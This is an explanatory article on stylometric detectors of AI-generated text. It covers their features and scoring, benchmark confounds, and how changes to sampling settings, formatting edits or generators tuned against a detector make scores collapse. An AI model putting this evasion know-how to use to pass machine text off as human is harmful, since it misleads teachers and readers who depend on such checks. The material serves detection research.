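# Stylometric detection of AI-generated text: why high test scores do not survive generators tuned to evade it

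## How stylometric detectors work and how they are scored

A stylometric detector is a program that measures a text's style, such as how varied the vocabulary is, how long the sentences are and how often the most common words appear, to decide whether a person or a language model wrote it. Many of these programs score above 95% on benchmark tests but can do much worse on text from a source absent from their training data. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scored 97.34 out of 100 on a 2025 benchmark, enough for second place on the leaderboard. The detector mislabeled as human 23.25% of the texts they tested from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than the training data.

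Both figures are accurate, but interpreting them together requires knowing how a detector classifies a text and what each score measures.

### Where the method comes from

Stylometry developed as a way to tell human authors apart. Its best-known success concerns the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were the two candidates for the authorship of twelve disputed essays. Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve to Madison in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963) and published the full study as a book in 1964.

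The obvious measurement was useless to them. An earlier count had put the mean sentence length at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Words tied to a subject were dangerous, since the rate of "war" goes up in any essay about armies, whoever writes it. That left function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that fill out a sentence on any topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, Madison about once in every 6,000. In one of their two analyses Mosteller and Wallace multiplied the rate x of each chosen word by a weight w and added up the products:

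y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Mosteller and Wallace chose the weights so that Hamilton's papers scored high and Madison's low. They used about half of the papers of known authorship to choose the weights and kept the other half as a check, because a rule tends to look best on the texts used to make it. They also pointed out that such weights suit new texts only if those texts closely resemble the old ones. Otherwise, they wrote, "there is an additional slump".

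Detectors of AI text treat the generator as the author, where a generator is a language model together with any tuning it has had. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, state the underlying assumption that AI text has common statistical properties across models, subject areas and degrees of AI involvement. Identifying Hamilton's writing did not require such a broad assumption. He was one man with a finished body of work, there was only one other candidate, and he did not know that anyone would count how often he used "upon". But a generator's owner can retrain it, a user may be able to change how it samples words, a competitor can release another one, and anyone with access to a detector can find out which texts it flags.

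### From text to verdict

A feature-based detector first turns the text into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Each number is a stylometric feature, a measurable property of the writing. Shan and colleagues use 14 features. Pudasaini and colleagues began with 38, including the number of paragraphs and the number of grammatical mistakes, and kept 30.

Several of the standard features are easy to work out by hand. Take this text:

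> The river rose in the night. By morning the water had reached the steps of the church and the road.

It has 20 words in two sentences. The word "the" occurs six times and nothing else repeats, so there are 15 distinct words and the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) is 15/20 = 0.75. The sentences have 6 and 14 words, so the mean length is 10 and the spread (standard deviation) is 4. Detectors use the spread because human writers supposedly mix short and long sentences more than machines do, the rationale given in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026). Eleven of the 20 words ("the" six times, then "in", "by", "had", "of" and "and") would be on any list of very common words, a share of 0.55. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021) included such features in *Feature-based detection of automated language models* because they expected people to use the most common words less than language models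 do.

Twenty words are far too few for these measurements to mean much. Changing "the road" to "a road" raises the type-token ratio to 0.80. In Pudasaini and colleagues' data, the average gap between human and machine texts on this feature was only 0.035 in one benchmark and 0.018 in another, and the machine texts scored higher in the first but lower in the second. A detector therefore needs longer texts and many features.

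The classifier combines them. It is a formula whose weights come from training on texts of known origin. Logistic regression, the kind of classifier that Shan and colleagues trained, is essentially the weighted sum from the *Federalist* study with one step added:

score = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a feature rescaled so that 0 is the training average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Training sets the βs, and σ maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector uses only type-token ratio and sentence-length spread, with invented weights of 0.8 and −1.5, and β₀ is 0. A text with values of +1.2 and −0.5 on those features has a sum of 0.96 + 0.75 = 1.71, which gives a score of 0.85.

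The detector compares the score with a threshold and labels the text as machine-written if the score is higher. The example text, which scored 0.85, is labeled machine-written at a threshold of 0.5 and human-written at 0.9. Its score can be interpreted as an 85% chance that a machine wrote it only if the texts being tested come from the same sources as the training data, in the same proportions, and even then it may be inaccurate.

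### How a generator picks its words

The features of a machine-generated text depend partly on the model and partly on how its words are sampled. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one according to the decoding settings. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, define the common settings as follows.

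- **Temperature** (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. Below 1 the likely tokens gain, and as T approaches 0 the likeliest token always wins.
- **Top-k** keeps the k likeliest tokens and discards the rest.
- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- **A repetition penalty** makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again.

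Suppose only four words could follow "The river rose in the". The first row gives invented probabilities for them, and the other rows show how each setting changes those probabilities.

| Setting | night | spring | dark | valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
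| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of candidates for the next word at every step, while top-p keeps a handful when the next word is nearly certain and perhaps hundreds when many words are plausible.

Over a few hundred words, these small changes add up to a different style. With a low temperature, a small k or a small p, the model picks the most likely words more often, so its text tends to be more repetitive. Dubois and colleagues found that text from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a less varied vocabulary than human text at a temperature of 0.5 and a more varied one at 1.0.

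Users cannot always change these settings. Developers who call GPT-6 Astra must leave temperature and top-p out of their requests, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Whoever runs a downloadable model can choose its settings. Even when users cannot change the settings, they may not stay constant, because the company can still change them.

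### Other kinds of detector

Hand-designed features are one approach among several, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for another.

A style embedding is a vector computed by a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together, whatever their topic. It serves the same purpose as the feature vector, but the network learns the dimensions during training, and it is hard to say what any one of them measures. A likelihood-based detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is, on the premise that human writing is less predictable than machine writing. DetectGPT and Binoculars are well-known examples, and neither needs training on labelled human and machine texts. A fine-tuned neural classifier does need such training. Its builders take an existing language model, often RoBERTa, and train it further to separate the two classes. Because the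 classifier works on the raw text, it can use any difference between the classes, including topic. Watermarking differs from all of these methods because the generator's operator must plant a statistical pattern in the text for a checker to find later.

Stylometric and neural detectors pick up different things. Shan and colleagues compared their 14-feature stylometric classifier with EditLens, a neural detector built to recognise AI editing, using AUROC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In separating human texts from AI-edited ones, the better version of EditLens scored 0.97 and the stylometric classifier 0.80. In separating AI-edited texts from wholly AI-generated ones, EditLens scored 0.85 and the stylometric classifier 0.98. So when one kind of detector fails on some kind of text, the other may or may not fail too.

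### What the scores count

Pudasaini and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about 6% of the human texts and missed about 2% of the machine texts on its home benchmark. The first column below applies those rates to 1,000 texts of each kind. The second uses invented figures to show what a stricter threshold might do. The third uses the original threshold and the miss rate for GPT-5.2, assuming the human texts stay the same.

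| | Home benchmark | Stricter threshold | GPT-5.2 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 980 | 850 | 767 |
| Machine texts missed | 20 | 150 | 233 |
| Human texts flagged | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Human texts cleared | 940 | 990 | 940 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| Precision | 94.2% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| F1 | 96.1% | 91.4% | 84.0% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| Detection rate | 98% | 85% | 76.7% |

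Accuracy is the share of all 2,000 texts that the detector labels correctly, which is (980 + 940) / 2,000 in the first column. It can hide poor detection of machine texts. In the third column, the detector misses nearly a quarter of them, but accuracy is still above 85% because it labels most human texts correctly. Accuracy also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Fröhling and Zubiaga object to this, arguing that wrongly flagging a human author can be especially harmful. The false positive rate measures only that error. It is the share of human texts wrongly labelled as machine-written, here 60 out of 1,000.

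F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which many papers call recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written (980 out of 1,040), and recall is the share of machine texts that the detector flags (980 out of 1,000). F1 ignores human texts that the detector cleared, and it changes with the mix of human and machine texts in the test. The 97.34 on the leaderboard and the 96.1 in the table come from nearly the same error rates. The leaderboard score is higher because the benchmark had about nine machine texts for every five human ones, and a larger share of machine texts raises precision.

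AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human text. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value below 0.5 means that the human text gets the higher machine score in most pairs, which accuracy can hide. When Fröhling and Zubiaga trained a detector on unrestricted output from the small version of GPT-2 and tested it on output from the same model with top-k set to 40, accuracy was 0.487, close to chance, but the AUROC was 0.302.

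AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that no university could defend, so a more practical measure is the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Researchers set the threshold so that, say, 5% of the human texts are flagged, then count how many machine texts score above it. Shan and colleagues report that EditLens, which had an AUROC of 0.97 on edited text, caught 91% of the edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%. That 5% describes only the human texts used to set the threshold, and the detector may flag people who write differently more often.

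### Three kinds of change

Each of these scores measures how a detector performed on a particular collection of texts, with a particular generator and settings. Three different changes can make the score a poor guide to how the detector will perform on new text.

The mildest change is to the decoding settings. The model's probabilities stay the same and only the sampling differs, but the features still shift, as the vocabulary measurements on Llama-3.2-3B show. A larger change is a new generator, whose different training data and tuning alter the probabilities themselves. This happens with every model release, whether or not anyone wants to avoid detection. Neither change has any particular relation to the detector's threshold, so the text may become easier or harder to catch. The detector that missed 23.25% of the GPT-5.2 texts missed under 1% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts, though both generators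 were new to it.

In deliberate adaptation, someone adjusts the generator, or picks among its outputs, to get low scores from the detector, so the text's features shift in whatever direction lowers the score. Past results on new models say little about how far scores can fall, because none of those models was tuned to exploit the detector's blind spots. Even if a detector works on ten new generators, it has not been tested against an eleventh tuned to evade it. But a detector that fails that test may still catch most people who paste in a chatbot's first answer.

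## Tests on familiar data: why the scores are high

In a familiar-data test, the test texts come from the same generators and sources as the training texts. Feature-based detectors do very well on such tests, partly because language models write in a measurably different style from people. It is also partly because researchers tend to collect human and machine texts in different ways, which leaves traces that a classifier can use to tell them apart. How much each factor contributes varies greatly between benchmarks.

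### The case for features

Feature-based detectors are easy to build and, unlike watermarks, need no access to the generator. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million words in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*. Simple methods have also done well in contests. In a 2024 detection contest that Przystalski and colleagues describe, a classifier using weighted word counts came third and beat every neural baseline. In the 2025 edition, their own pipeline, which they had not optimised for the contest, had an F1 of 0.823 against the winner's 0.898.

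A teacher can also explain a feature-based verdict to the student. In the invented logistic regression example, varied vocabulary contributed 0.96 to the sum of 1.71, and evenly sized sentences contributed 0.75. The student can check the counts or object that the assignment called for sentences of that kind. For classifiers made of decision trees, a method called SHAP divides the score among the features in a similar way. Such a breakdown explains how the classifier reached its score, but the score may still be wrong. When Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to study their detector's errors, the features that best separated human from AI text on familiar data were also the most sensitive to text type, formatting and length.

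The most important argument for features is that they pick up real differences. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared human and model continuations of the same texts, so topic and genre could not easily explain the result. They took 8,290 human texts of six kinds, from academic writing to film and television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3) and asked each to write the next 500 words in the same style and tone. They then compared each model's version with the human author's second passage. In every passage they counted 66 lexical, grammatical and rhetorical features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

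GPT-4o's writing differed most from people's in its use of dense, noun-heavy sentences. One of its sentences begins "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", where "leaning on his agility" is a present participial clause. A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "development". The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the average difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

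| Feature | GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| Nominalisations | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination ("clear and simple") | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| "That" clauses as subject | 2.6 | 0.77 |

This style seems to come from instruction tuning. Each size of Llama 3 has a base version, which continues a text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training in answering questions and carrying out tasks. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions had much the same style as GPT-4o. The 70-billion-parameter models wrote in roughly the same style as the 8-billion ones, so there is no reason to expect the differences to fade just because models get bigger. But if tuning creates the style, a developer who tunes a model differently may get a different style.

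Using these differences, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, typically separated human texts from those of a single model with 93–98% accuracy. It did so even when Reinhart and colleagues trained it on one corpus and tested it on another built the same way from different human texts. Logistic regression did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75% on the base versions of Llama.

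### High scores on short texts

Przystalski and colleagues tested much shorter texts, of about ten sentences. They took the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Orca and Falcon to describe the same subjects in ten sentences. They gave the models only the name of each subject.

The researchers compared two sets of features. One was StyloMetrix, a ready-made collection of 196 measures of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. The other contained 3,000 frequencies of words, parts of speech and grammatical relations, alone or in short sequences. They used each set with LightGBM, a classifier that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Texts on the same subject never appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could not score well by memorising subjects.

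In the harder task, the classifier had to decide which of the six models had written a text, or whether it came from Wikipedia. Przystalski and colleagues scored this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored 0.72 with StyloMetrix and 0.87 with the 3,000 frequencies. Most errors came from mistaking one model's text for another's, and with the frequencies the classifier recognised 98% of the Wikipedia texts.

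In two-class tests of Wikipedia against one model at a time, accuracy was 94–99% with StyloMetrix and 98–100% with the frequencies. GPT-4 was the hardest to tell from Wikipedia, at 94% and 98%. The lowest two-class accuracy in the paper's abstract, 79%, is for telling LLaMA 2 from Orca and involves no human texts.

GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite". Its grammar varied less from text to text than Wikipedia's, and it used fewer names and dates. The last two differences may have little to do with human writing in general, since encyclopedias are full of names and dates, and thousands of contributors will vary more than one model. Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026) raise this objection in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* and add that Wikipedia's contributors increasingly use AI themselves. Przystalski and colleagues had foreseen that AI use would be a problem and took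 more than half of their initial sample from a March 2022 snapshot, made before ChatGPT existed. They accept that their results apply only to encyclopedic introductions.

Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report an even higher score in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*. They collected 100 comments that members of the public had sent to the Japanese government, and had seven AI systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini, write 50 comments each. A random forest using function words, pairs of neighbouring parts of speech and phrase patterns classified 99.8% of the 450 texts correctly, with a single error on a human comment. In an online survey, 403 people did poorly when they judged a small selection of the same texts, so stylometry can evidently detect differences that readers miss.

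But all the human comments came from one government website, and the AI prompts gave only a role, such as "business person", and a title. The machine comments were also longer, averaging 711 to 1,137 characters depending on the system, compared with 661 for the human comments. Zaitsu and colleagues used relative frequencies to limit the effect of length, but the two groups still differed in ways other than authorship.

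### When the source gives the answer away

If all the human texts in a benchmark came from a newspaper that spells "per cent" as two words, while the models wrote "percent", a classifier could score very well by checking this one spelling. It would then flag American journalists' articles as AI-generated whenever they used "percent". Statisticians call this problem confounding. Authorship and source vary together, so the test results cannot separate their effects.

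Some real benchmarks contain cruder giveaways. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a collection for testing detectors. They found simple signs of machine generation in 98.5% of its Claude texts, such as a refusal to do the task or an opening like "Sure! Here is the academic article abstract:". *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), a survey of such collections, found that every one it analysed failed at least one quality check.

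In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, independent researcher Kirichenko (2026) tested how well a document's source predicts whether AI wrote it. The dataset had 1,882 Russian documents. The 803 human ones date from before 2022 and include news, fiction, scientific papers and translations. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote the other 1,079. A classifier using 22 style features had a median AUROC of 0.9973, and four formatting features alone reached 0.9775. A third classifier received only a label for the platform or model that each document came from. Its AUROC was 1.0, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged as AI-written every human document from a platform it had not seen in training.

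The score of 1.0 was nearly guaranteed, because no source in the corpus supplied both human and machine texts. It does not prove that the 22-feature classifier relied on the source, since that classifier never received the source label. But it makes the 0.9973 score hard to interpret, because a classifier could have scored just as well by recognising platforms, without learning anything about human writing.

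Formatting can decide a verdict, as Kirichenko found with one machine-written document. The software that prepared the texts used bold type to distinguish headings from ordinary prose, then removed all markup. Kirichenko deleted the document's bold markers and ran it through again. The cleaned text was the same 14,485 characters, but the number of bold passages fell from 76 to zero, and some lines that had counted as headings now counted as prose. Six versions of the classifier that had put the probability of machine authorship at 0.97 or higher now put it at 0.23 or lower. Across a panel of 60 documents, the same kind of change reversed only about 2% of verdicts.

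Kirichenko also checked whether different ways of scoring a text agree. Each model did the same assignment twice, once from a neutral brief and once with a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Four procedures scored the results: a style index with weights fixed in advance, a trained classifier, a likelihood-based measure and a language model acting as judge. The first three gave lower machine scores to the texts that followed the request, while the judge gave them higher ones. The 95% confidence interval for each of the four differences excluded zero.

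This disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge's average rose by only 0.5 points out of 100 and the judge gave 86% of all documents one of two scores. The breakdown of the style index is more informative. Its overall score fell by 1.8 points because the part based on formatting fell by 3.4, while the part based on style rose by 1.7. By this index, asking a model to avoid machine style made its style slightly more machine-like.

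Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, looked for confounding inside a neural classifier that they had fine-tuned on student essays and that scored above 97% on familiar data. They searched for neurons that responded strongly to topic keywords in both human and machine texts, reasoning that such neurons track the subject rather than the author. Switching off 20 of them, about 0.05% of the total, did not reduce accuracy on familiar data and raised it by up to 6.9 percentage points on other collections. Reliance on topic had therefore caused some of the detector's errors, but a gain of this size leaves most of the errors on some collections unexplained.

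Feature-based detectors have no neurons to switch off, but Borile and Abrate also name two standard stylometric features, sentence length and vocabulary variety, as confounders. They think differences in these features reflect how researchers assembled the training data more than how machines write. Their experiment mainly concerned topic and did not test this, but work by Fredrick and Craven (2025), cited by Kirichenko, gives it some support. In that work, whether machine texts had more or less varied vocabulary than human texts depended on which group of humans they were compared with.

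### How far scores fall when the texts match

Defenders of stylometric features can reply that these faults come from careless corpora, and that careful ones match the human and machine texts on topic, length and format. Reinhart and colleagues matched topic, genre and approximate length, and their classifier still did well. In a test where the possible sources were a human author and all six models, it misclassified 4.2% of the machine texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as machine-written.

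Fiction gives similar results. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) compared stories by people and models written from the same prompts. Judged only by their most common words, each model's stories were much alike, while the human stories varied widely. Pawłowski and Walkowiak matched the human and machine texts more closely. They had five models summarise 744 passages from twentieth-century French-language fiction, then write new stories from the summaries in the style of the original writers. A classifier using the 100 most frequent words told human from machine texts with 96.85% accuracy. Labelling every text as machine-written would have scored 81%, because about four in five were.

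Even this corpus contained a trace of how the researchers had made it. The machine stories fell into two distinct groups, and neither genre, date nor the author's origin explained the split. It arose because many of the first attempts had been too short, so Pawłowski and Walkowiak had sent the models a second prompt asking for a longer story. The stories that had needed this second prompt could be identified from the frequencies of common words alone.

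*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) measures the effect of format most directly. The researchers took ten collections of scientific texts from six published benchmarks and trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length, type-token ratio and the rates of punctuation marks and line breaks. No feature depended on which words a text contained. To remove formatting differences, they then replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, made quotation marks and dashes uniform, and trained the classifier again. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes, for seven of the ten collections.

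| Collection | Original formatting | Uniform formatting |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 |

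In the three arXiv collections, the human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the models' abstracts were unbroken blocks of text. In the SemEval-2024 collection, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space was enough to tell them apart with 99% accuracy. Without such cues, the score fell to about 0.73–0.75 (random guessing would give 0.5). In the other seven collections, it fell by at most 0.027. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the remaining signal in GPABench2 and CHEAT to a difference in average word length, which they regard as a real difference in style.

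Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested whether existing detectors respond to such cues. They gave machine-written arXiv abstracts the line breaks and spacing of the human ones without changing a word. Compared with a control edit, this reversed 42–58% of the correct verdicts on those abstracts from a public neural detector that had not been trained on these benchmarks. That detector had caught fewer than half of the abstracts before the edit. (The paper's own abstract gives 20–27%, which matches the average fall in the machine score.) The average score from RADAR, another public detector, hardly changed.

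Making the formatting uniform before training also improved scores on other data. Detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained on the collections with formatting cues had a macro-F1 of 0.33 on collections without those cues, the same as giving every text one label. Detectors trained with uniform formatting scored 0.65.

Scores also fall when the generated text matches the human text more closely in content. *Can we spot fake public comments generated by ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)?*, a 2024 study, used the same 100 Japanese comments as the later one and sometimes gave ChatGPT a human comment to imitate. Zaitsu and colleagues report that these imitations were closer in style to the human comments than the texts ChatGPT wrote from a title alone, and that accuracy dropped to about 90%. For a Russian collection from 2024, Kirichenko reports a wider range, with accuracy of 99% on freely generated texts,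 77% on machine paraphrases and 62% on machine translations, although the models also differed between the tasks.

The effect of careful matching ranges from almost nothing to more than a quarter of the score, and a clear difference in style remains in most of these corpora. But Przystalski and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.7, so their 98% accuracy on GPT-4 applies to that setting.

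## Tests that keep the generator and change its settings

A detector trained on one model's text can fail on new text from that model if someone changes how the model samples words. Fröhling and Zubiaga showed this in 2021 with GPT-2. They designed features to measure four flaws that earlier researchers had noticed in machine text.

| Expected flaw | What the features measure |
|---|---|
| Little variety | The mix of parts of speech, the use of names, and how often a text refers back to someone in other words ("the mayor", "she") |
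| Repetition | The shares of very common words and of unique words, and the overlap in wording and grammar between neighbouring sentences |
| Incoherence | Whether the same people and things recur from one sentence to the next, and whether words occur together as they do in human text |
| Lack of purpose | How strongly the vocabulary falls into about 200 categories, such as sentiment and logic, and the share of words with specific content |

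The detector also used simple counts, readability scores and measures of punctuation and paragraphing. A small neural network, which had outperformed three other kinds of classifier in trials, combined the features.

### One model, two ways of sampling

Most of the machine texts came from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the largest, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI had published samples from each at two settings. Untruncated samples could use the whole vocabulary at every step, while truncated samples were limited to the 40 most likely tokens (top-k = 40). For each of the four combinations of model and setting, Fröhling and Zubiaga used 250,000 machine texts for training and 5,000 for testing, with equal numbers of human web texts. The table gives the AUROC of a detector trained on the texts in the row and tested on those in the column.

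| Training texts | Small, untruncated | Large, untruncated | Small, k = 40 | Large, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untruncated | 0.964 | 0.838 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
| Large, untruncated | 0.937 | 0.836 | 0.434 | 0.382 |
| Small, k = 40 | 0.247 | 0.328 | 0.975 | 0.924 |
| Large, k = 40 | 0.223 | 0.322 | 0.967 | 0.932 |

Changing the model's size did little harm to detection. A detector trained on small GPT-2 did as well on untruncated text from large GPT-2 as one trained on the large version. But every score fell below 0.5 when the sampling changed.

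The results for GPT-3 show the same pattern. Its samples were also truncated, with top-p at 0.85. A detector trained on only 1,604 of them scored 0.821 on truncated text from small GPT-2 and 0.234 on untruncated text from the same model. A detector trained on untruncated small GPT-2 text scored only 0.302 on that model's truncated text. For these features, the sampling method mattered more for detection than the model did.

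One group of features compared a text's word pairs with those in the training texts, which might have tied the detectors too closely to their training data. Fröhling and Zubiaga repeated the test without that group, but the detectors still failed on text generated with the other sampling method.

### Why the scores fall below 0.5

If the features had carried no information about the new texts, these AUROC values would have been close to 0.5. At 0.247, the features still separate the two kinds of text, but they tend to rank human text as more likely to be AI-generated than AI text. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.753.

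A user who does not know the generator's settings cannot tell when to reverse the scores. The detector trained on truncated text from small GPT-2 had an accuracy of 0.338 on untruncated text from the same model, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stricter threshold, the usual way to protect human authors, does not help much either, because the texts with the highest machine scores tend to be human when the ranking is backwards.

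A sign reversal occurs when a feature is higher in machine text under one condition and lower under another. The most likely cause here is the treatment of rare words. Each rare word is improbable, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, so a model that can draw on all of them occasionally picks an odd one, which makes its text more varied than human writing. Limiting the model to 40 candidates at each step removes these odd choices and makes the text more repetitive than human writing.

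People use words that truncation rules out. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checked how highly each model ranked the words the writers had chosen. The median rank was between 1 and 2, so the writers mostly chose words near the top of the ranking. But the mean rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text, because some choices were far down the list. Truncation at k = 10 would have excluded about 18% of the writers' choices, and at k = 50 about 8%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 with k = 10, truncation excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words.

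Developers truncate anyway because readers prefer the result. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito and Callison-Burch (2019) compared top-k, top-p and untruncated sampling. They concluded that improvements in sampling had mainly made text more convincing to people, while introducing statistical oddities that a program can easily detect. Even excerpts of several sentences could fool expert raters more than 30% of the time. According to Fröhling and Zubiaga, the study's neural classifier was 88% accurate on text from a large GPT-2 model with k = 40, but 79% accurate without truncation.

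More recent models show the same pattern among truncated settings. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each setting of six models, using only two features: how predictable a text was to another language model, and how varied its word sequences were. As k rose from 1 to 15, the average AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.924. Because each classifier was tested at the setting it was trained on, these scores measure how much evidence each setting leaves in the text, not whether a detector built for one setting works at another.

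How well each kind of feature works also depends on the sampling method. Fröhling and Zubiaga trained detectors on one group of features at a time and tested them on text from small GPT-2. Features based on names had an accuracy of 0.795 on untruncated text and 0.725 on truncated text. Accuracy fell from 0.747 to 0.618 for features that track references to the same person or thing, but rose from 0.792 to 0.821 for vocabulary variety. Confused references seem to be more useful for detecting untruncated text, and word statistics for detecting truncated text.

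### Why one setting cannot match every feature

An example with invented numbers shows how a score can fall below 0.5. Suppose a detector uses only the type-token ratio. It was trained on heavily truncated text, so it treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing. Three human texts have ratios of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, an average of 0.70. The same model writes three texts at each of three settings.

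| Setting | Ratios of the machine texts | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truncation | 0.57, 0.61, 0.68 | 0.62 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Light truncation | 0.65, 0.69, 0.76 | 0.70 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| No truncation | 0.72, 0.79, 0.83 | 0.78 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

The machine average starts below the human average and ends above it, so if it changes smoothly, the two must be equal at some setting in between. A smooth change is plausible for temperature, which can be adjusted by any amount. Because k can only take whole-number values, the machine average may skip the exact human value, but it will usually come close.

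Light truncation is the worst case for this detector. At the crossing point, the machine and human ratios overlap almost completely, so no threshold on this feature can separate them. Without truncation, a second threshold that flags unusually high ratios would solve the problem.

A detector that uses other features may still succeed, because different features cross the human average at different settings. Dubois and colleagues measured several kinds of vocabulary variety in texts that Llama-3.2-3B wrote from the same prompts at 37 settings. The table shows three of these measures. MTLD is the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops below 0.72. The next column is the share of distinct words that occur only once, and the growth exponent describes how fast new words appear as a text gets longer.

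| Source | MTLD | Words used once | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 94.6 | 34.9% | 0.595 |
| k = 10 | 51.0 | 32.5% | 0.649 |
| k = 50 | 75.7 | 34.8% | 0.626 |
| k = 100 | 81.7 | 36.0% | 0.637 |
| k = 1,000 | 102.5 | 36.0% | 0.646 |
| Untruncated, temperature 1 | 121.4 | 38.1% | 0.665 |

At k = 50, the share of words used once almost exactly matches the human value, but MTLD is still 20% too low. MTLD reaches the human value somewhere between k = 100 and k = 1,000, but by then the share of words used once has passed it. The growth exponent is too high at every value of k. A user with one number to adjust and many features to match will generally fail to match some of them.

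Generated text can match human writing more easily when a detector measures fewer features. Garcés Arias and colleagues used only two, and their lowest detection scores came from contrastive search, a method with two adjustable numbers that picks among likely words while penalising repetition. At some settings the AUROC was as low as 0.53, even though the classifier had been trained on text generated at the same setting. The text was not necessarily good, since human raters gave contrastive search an average of 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.26 for human writing.

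### Training on many settings at once

Fröhling and Zubiaga tried to remedy this by training a detector on all four kinds of GPT-2 text. It had an accuracy of 0.785 on the mixture, but only 0.682 on truncated text from large GPT-2, compared with 0.858 for a detector trained on that kind alone. A detector also trained on text from GPT-3 and Grover, a model built to write news articles, had an accuracy of 0.755 over all sources, ranging from 0.880 on truncated text from small GPT-2 to 0.510, little better than chance, on GPT-3. Fröhling and Zubiaga say that a version without the word-pair features did better.

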